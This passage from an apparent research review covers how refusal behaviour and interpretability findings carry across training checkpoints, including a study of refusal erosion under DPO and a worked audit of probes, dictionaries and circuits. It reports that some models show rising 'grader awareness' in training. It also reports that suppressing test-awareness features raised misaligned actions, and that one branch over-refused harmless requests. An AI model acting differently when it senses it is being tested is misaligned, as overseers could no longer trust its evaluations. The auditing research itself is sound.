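Early events in training may still matter even if the features present then are later replaced. Kwok and colleagues found that image classifiers were most sensitive to tiny disturbances at the very start of training. If language models behave the same way, the period when features are least durable may also have the most influence on which solution a run reaches. Stability over time and agreement between runs would then be separate properties, so evidence about one would not establish the other.

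None of the single-run studies can test the prediction about repeated runs, because a feature that lasts throughout one run may never form in another. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with additional seeds, the number of lasting features varied by at most 12% and features again formed early, but they did not report whether the individual features matched. Two runs could each have fifty lasting features and share none of them. Nandan and colleagues found that most universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next, which they could establish only because they followed five replicates together.

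Researchers could extend that comparison to features by training a crosscoder on checkpoints from several replicates. A crosscoder has separate decoders, so the runs do not need to share coordinates, and the PolyPythias collection already contains suitable checkpoints. A feature with a high decoder norm in only one run might depend on that run's seed, but researchers would need to retrain the crosscoder with new seeds of its own to rule out an artefact.

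## Auditing checkpoints that behave alike

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that checkpoints that behave alike may respond differently to further training. Developers often test a checkpoint's behaviour to judge whether it is ready for its next stage of training, and treat two checkpoints with equal scores as interchangeable. This is safe only if both would respond alike to that training.

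### Six branches of one model

Lu and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, which had trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. Only the text in this final window of pretraining differed:

- general web pages
- web pages selected with a different quality filter
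- writing about values and about how AI models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then went through the same two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they learned to imitate 100,000 example replies, some of which refuse harmful requests. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they trained on 60,000 pairs of replies, and each step raised the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The pairs reward helpfulness, so any loss of refusal during DPO is a side effect.

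After SFT, the branch with general web pages refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the branch with safety text 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. Their scores for following instructions and for general capability also differed by only about a point. Lu and colleagues then measured each branch's refusal erosion,

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses after each stage. A branch could end with a high refusal rate simply because it started with one, and subtracting the two rates removes that advantage.

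| Test set | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch therefore fell from 89.5% to 57.3%, and the safety branch from 88.2% to 64.2%. About two thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts.

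Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 300 characters. This could miscount replies that open with an apology and then comply, so they repeated the comparison with a classifier based on meaning. On five test sets, the average difference between the branches was 8.2 points with the classifier and 9.3 with the phrase list.

### How well the branches matched

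The match after SFT is weaker than it first appears. The safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25%, so a match on this test is uninformative.

The statistical evidence for a match is also weak. No branch's refusal rate differed significantly from the safety branch's after SFT, but each branch had only three runs, and the difference from the web branch was close to significant (p = 0.069). A joint test of all six branches gave F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04 for 18 runs). This does not undermine the main result, because the safety branch started slightly lower. The web branch started 1.3 points above it, and subtracting those points from the web branch's larger loss still leaves a gap of 6.9 points.

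A bigger gap in the evidence is that the three seeds vary fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but not the final window. Two web branches that saw the same pages in a different order might also have diverged somewhat by chance under DPO, and Lu and colleagues report no such pair. The nearest substitute is the branch with the other web filter, which gained no protection over the web branch.

### Content, order and type of update

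The mathematical text did not protect refusal either, and the writing about values had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. Synthetic educational text helped a lot on XSTest but little on AdvBench. After DPO, the educational-text branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59), so text on other subjects can also help.

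The final window also had some effect regardless of its content. A branch that skipped it and went straight to SFT lost 37.8 points of refusal, more than the web branch.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of the filtered web pages and 500 million tokens of the safety text, in opposite orders.

| Order of the two texts | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
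|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web pages | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The average erosion was 20.9 points with the safety text last and 35.9 with it first, although both branches had seen the same material. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had shown that a model's activations keep a readable trace of training order, and here the order also affected how the model responded to later training. The simplest explanation is forgetting, since 500 million tokens of web pages may have overwritten most of what the safety text had taught. But when the safety text came last, its effect survived SFT, which was the same for both branches.

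The effect does not depend on DPO. In another experiment, the web and safety branches were trained by reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward for each correct answer. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, which also had nothing to do with harmful requests, refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

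The result also held in a second model family. In Pythia-1B, again after about 50 billion tokens, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch. But these branches were less well matched, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6% after SFT. An auditor could have told them apart before DPO, so the Pythia result is stronger evidence that safety text slows the loss of refusals than that behavioural tests miss the difference between branches.

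The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse. In the OLMo experiment, the safety branch also refused more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' replies were. A branch that retains more of its refusal behavior is therefore not necessarily safer.

### Why the effect nearly vanished in a longer run

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison at later checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, always with a final window of 500 million tokens.

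| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Difference in erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above because this comparison includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true value could easily be zero. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint gave a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. The window's share of training therefore seems to matter more than its absolute size.

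This is only partly reassuring for models with long training runs. In a run of 4 trillion tokens, a 1% window would contain 40 billion tokens, which is more than the experiment tested. One of the three test sets, AdvBench, was also uninformative because both branches still refused more than 99% of its requests after DPO.

### Whether anyone has found the imprint inside the model

The evidence that the final window leaves an imprint is almost entirely behavioural. Lu and colleagues examined the internals of the web and safety branches in only one seed. DPO changed the weights of both by about 0.17% of their size and shifted their activations by similar amounts. A probe along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal did not cleanly separate the branches.

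These measurements rule out the idea that the safety branch kept its refusals because DPO hardly changed it. They give little information about what DPO changed, because two shifts of equal size can have different effects. For example, if a model refuses more readily the larger the first coordinate of its activation, then a shift of length 0.1 from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) weakens refusal, but a shift of the same length to (1, 0.1) does not.

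Finding the imprint might not require an interpretability tool. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing exceeds its score for complying. On nine of ten harmful prompts, the refusal score is higher by 1 point in branch A and by 3 points in branch B. Both branches comply with the tenth, so both refuse 90% of the prompts. If DPO then lowers the refusal score by 2 points relative to the compliance score on every prompt, branch A refuses none and branch B still refuses nine. Lu and colleagues recorded only whether each reply was a refusal, which would hide such a difference. This explanation is untested, but comparing the probability each branch assigns to the opening words of a refusal could reveal the difference before DPO begins.

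### Order effects among post-training stages

Similar effects occur between the stages that follow pretraining. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights for reinforcement learning either by SFT on correct solutions from a larger teacher model or by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher gives feedback on every token.

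Checkpoints prepared with SFT and with distillation had similar accuracy on mathematics and science questions, with SFT slightly ahead on average. All checkpoints then went through the same 260 steps of reinforcement learning. Those prepared with SFT finished at 33.4% to 36.8%, and those prepared with distillation at 38.5% to 43.1%. The ranges do not overlap, though they cover different starting checkpoints rather than repeated seeds. The randomness of the models' outputs did not explain the difference, since it was similar for many checkpoints in the two groups.

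Reversing the stages hurt performance. A student that had already improved through reinforcement learning fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation, even as its outputs became more like those of the teacher, which scored 42.1%. A student with only brief SFT started distillation at a lower score but finished higher, at about 35%.

Acikgoz and colleagues found a more useful warning sign in the share of the student's own tokens that the teacher's feedback would reinforce. This share differed sharply between students that went on to improve and those that got worse, while a standard measure of the distance between student and teacher did not separate them. In another experiment, it identified the best teacher for two of three students. A test designed around the next stage of training can therefore reveal more than a general benchmark. This comparison is less surprising than Lu and colleagues',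 though, because these checkpoints had gone through entirely different kinds of training, while theirs differed in only 1% of the text.

### How developers compare checkpoints now

Some developers already examine the internal features of successive checkpoints. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one checkpoint from post-training. Researchers confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable on other checkpoints, then used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. In tests of misaligned behaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation had risen most.

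The researchers also suppressed these features and other directions related to being tested. In 100 scenarios that tempted the final model to misbehave, this raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to at most 8% or 9%. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier checkpoint. So steering can affect two checkpoints differently even when a dictionary reconstructs both equally well.

Anthropic met the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. The effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, and a feature's effect had no clear relation to the change in its activation, so a feature that became more active did not necessarily become more influential.

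A dictionary can also miss a change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that signs of "grader awareness" (internal representations of being graded) increased during training in some coding tasks. Researchers detected the increase with a tool that translates activations into short written descriptions, and linear probes supported the result. Their SAEs did not capture it, either because they lacked the relevant features or because the procedure for interpreting those features was inadequate. The analysis used a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways, so it would need to be repeated to describe the released model.

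A developer may not have time to repeat slow tests on the final checkpoint. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran expert tests of biological risk on an earlier checkpoint, and relied on automated test scores to conclude that this checkpoint performed as well as the released model. The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early checkpoint for eight days. Anthropic expected the institute's findings on sabotage to hold for the final model, although the final model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often.

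Given the results of Lu and colleagues, equal scores on automated tests are poor evidence that two checkpoints will still match after a customer or the developer trains them further. The results don't refute the practice of using these tests to assess what a model can do now.

### When a model needs a new evaluation

Written rules mostly call for a new evaluation after a set time or a visible change in the model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to update their safety reports if they have reason to think their earlier justification no longer holds, for example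 because further post-training has materially changed a model's capabilities. It also calls for an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions.

A new model's assessment can rely partly on an earlier model's assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this, citing the fact that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. But lower capability does not guarantee lower risk in every respect. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, yet its alignment risk, though very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, according to its *System Card* (2026).

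New evidence can also change an assessment. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Such rules would probably not distinguish the web and safety branches after SFT, because no measured capability had changed much. To find the difference, a developer would have to test how each branch responds to more training.

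### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has studied one checkpoint of a chat model and holds three findings about how it refuses harmful requests:

- A linear probe detects harmful requests, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones by mistake.
- An SAE dictionary includes 20 features that affect refusal.
- A circuit description names four attention heads that carry information about harm to the start of the reply. Removing them lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 40%.

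The developer then announces a new version. The auditor first needs to know whether the new version inherits the old weights, because the next steps depend on this. The developer's records should settle the question, and comparing the two sets of weights can help if the auditor has access to them.

| What to recheck | If the model was trained further | If it was retrained from scratch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
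| Probe | Test it unchanged on labelled prompts and reset the threshold. Refit it if accuracy has dropped. | Align the two models' activations or train a new probe, then test it on labelled prompts. | Evidence |
| Dictionary | Check reconstruction, then reread the examples that activate the 20 features and suppress each feature again. | Train several new dictionaries with different seeds and look for features that respond to the same texts. | Evidence for the checks; judgement on how many features to test |
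| Circuit | Remove the same four heads again. | Look for heads with the same attention patterns, then remove those. | Judgement, with evidence that heads often differ between replicates |
| Response to more training | Run the next training stage on copies of both versions and compare erosion. | Do the same. | Evidence from small models if trained further; judgement if retrained |

#### If the model was trained further

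Probes often work on a successor checkpoint but can fail after ordinary fine-tuning, so the auditor starts by testing the old probe on new labelled data. Suppose the probe ranks requests as well as before but now flags 35 of 1,000 harmless ones. At the original false-positive rate of 1%, it would rarely flag more than about 16. The probe still works, but its threshold needs to change.

Good reconstruction is only the first check on the dictionary. If suppressing a feature used to lower refusal by 10 points and now lowers it by 1, the feature's old description may still be accurate, but the feature no longer explains much of the model's behaviour.

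The old dictionary may also lack features that formed during the new training. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, propose fine-tuning one dictionary in stages on different combinations of model and data to see which features change. Another option is to train a crosscoder on both versions, but its results need careful interpretation. Other work in the same publication found that many features a crosscoder assigned to only one of two models responded to texts that seemed unrelated to each other. Such a feature is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that there is a new mechanism.

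The circuit test can also mislead. Suppose that removing the four heads now lowers refusal only from 90% to 80%. The heads may have become less important, or other heads may take over when these four are removed. Bali and colleagues note that transformers can contain such backup circuits, which become active only when the main one is damaged. To distinguish these cases, the auditor can copy the four heads' outputs from a harmful request into the model's processing of a harmless one. If the model then refuses, the heads still carry the signal. Choosing this test is a judgement call, because the studies of single training runs mostly followed features rather than complete circuits.

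The last step addresses the problem Lu and colleagues identified. The auditor, or the developer on the auditor's behalf, runs the planned next stage on a copy of each version and measures refusal before and after. The length of the trial is again a judgement. In the main experiment, 469 DPO steps produced a difference of 8.2 points between the web and safety branches, while about 160 steps with another set of preferences produced a difference of only 2.3 points.

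Shorter trials therefore need more test prompts. With 1,000 prompts per model and refusal rates near 60%, the difference between two independently measured rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An 8-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a 2-point gap could. Testing both versions on the same prompts usually reduces this error, and repeating the trial with several seeds shows how much the refusal rate varies between training runs.

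#### If the model was retrained from scratch

The auditor should not expect the old probe or dictionary to work without alignment or retraining.

The old description of the circuit is best treated as a hypothesis, since the new model might perform the same task with different parts. The search can start in the same layers as before. In the models that Bali and colleagues compared, a head's best match was usually at a similar depth, although matches for heads in the middle layers were more often in neighbouring layers. A head with a similar attention pattern is only a candidate, and the auditor still has to test what happens when it is removed. If no head matches, the auditor needs to search for the function itself, since the new model may carry the same information by another route.

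Finding a feature in only one of the two models does not show how it got there. When Anthropic compared models from different developers, it found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to provide copyrighted material. Anthropic could not tell from its method whether such features came from a deliberate choice or emerged unintentionally from the training data. For replicates, the random seed is another possible cause, and only more training runs could rule it out.

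#### What to ask the developer

Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report both a model's test scores and what it was trained on last. An auditor of a successor could use this information to judge when a trial of the next training stage is most urgent. Training records can be wrong, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found for one Pythia model, but the trial itself does not depend on their being correct.
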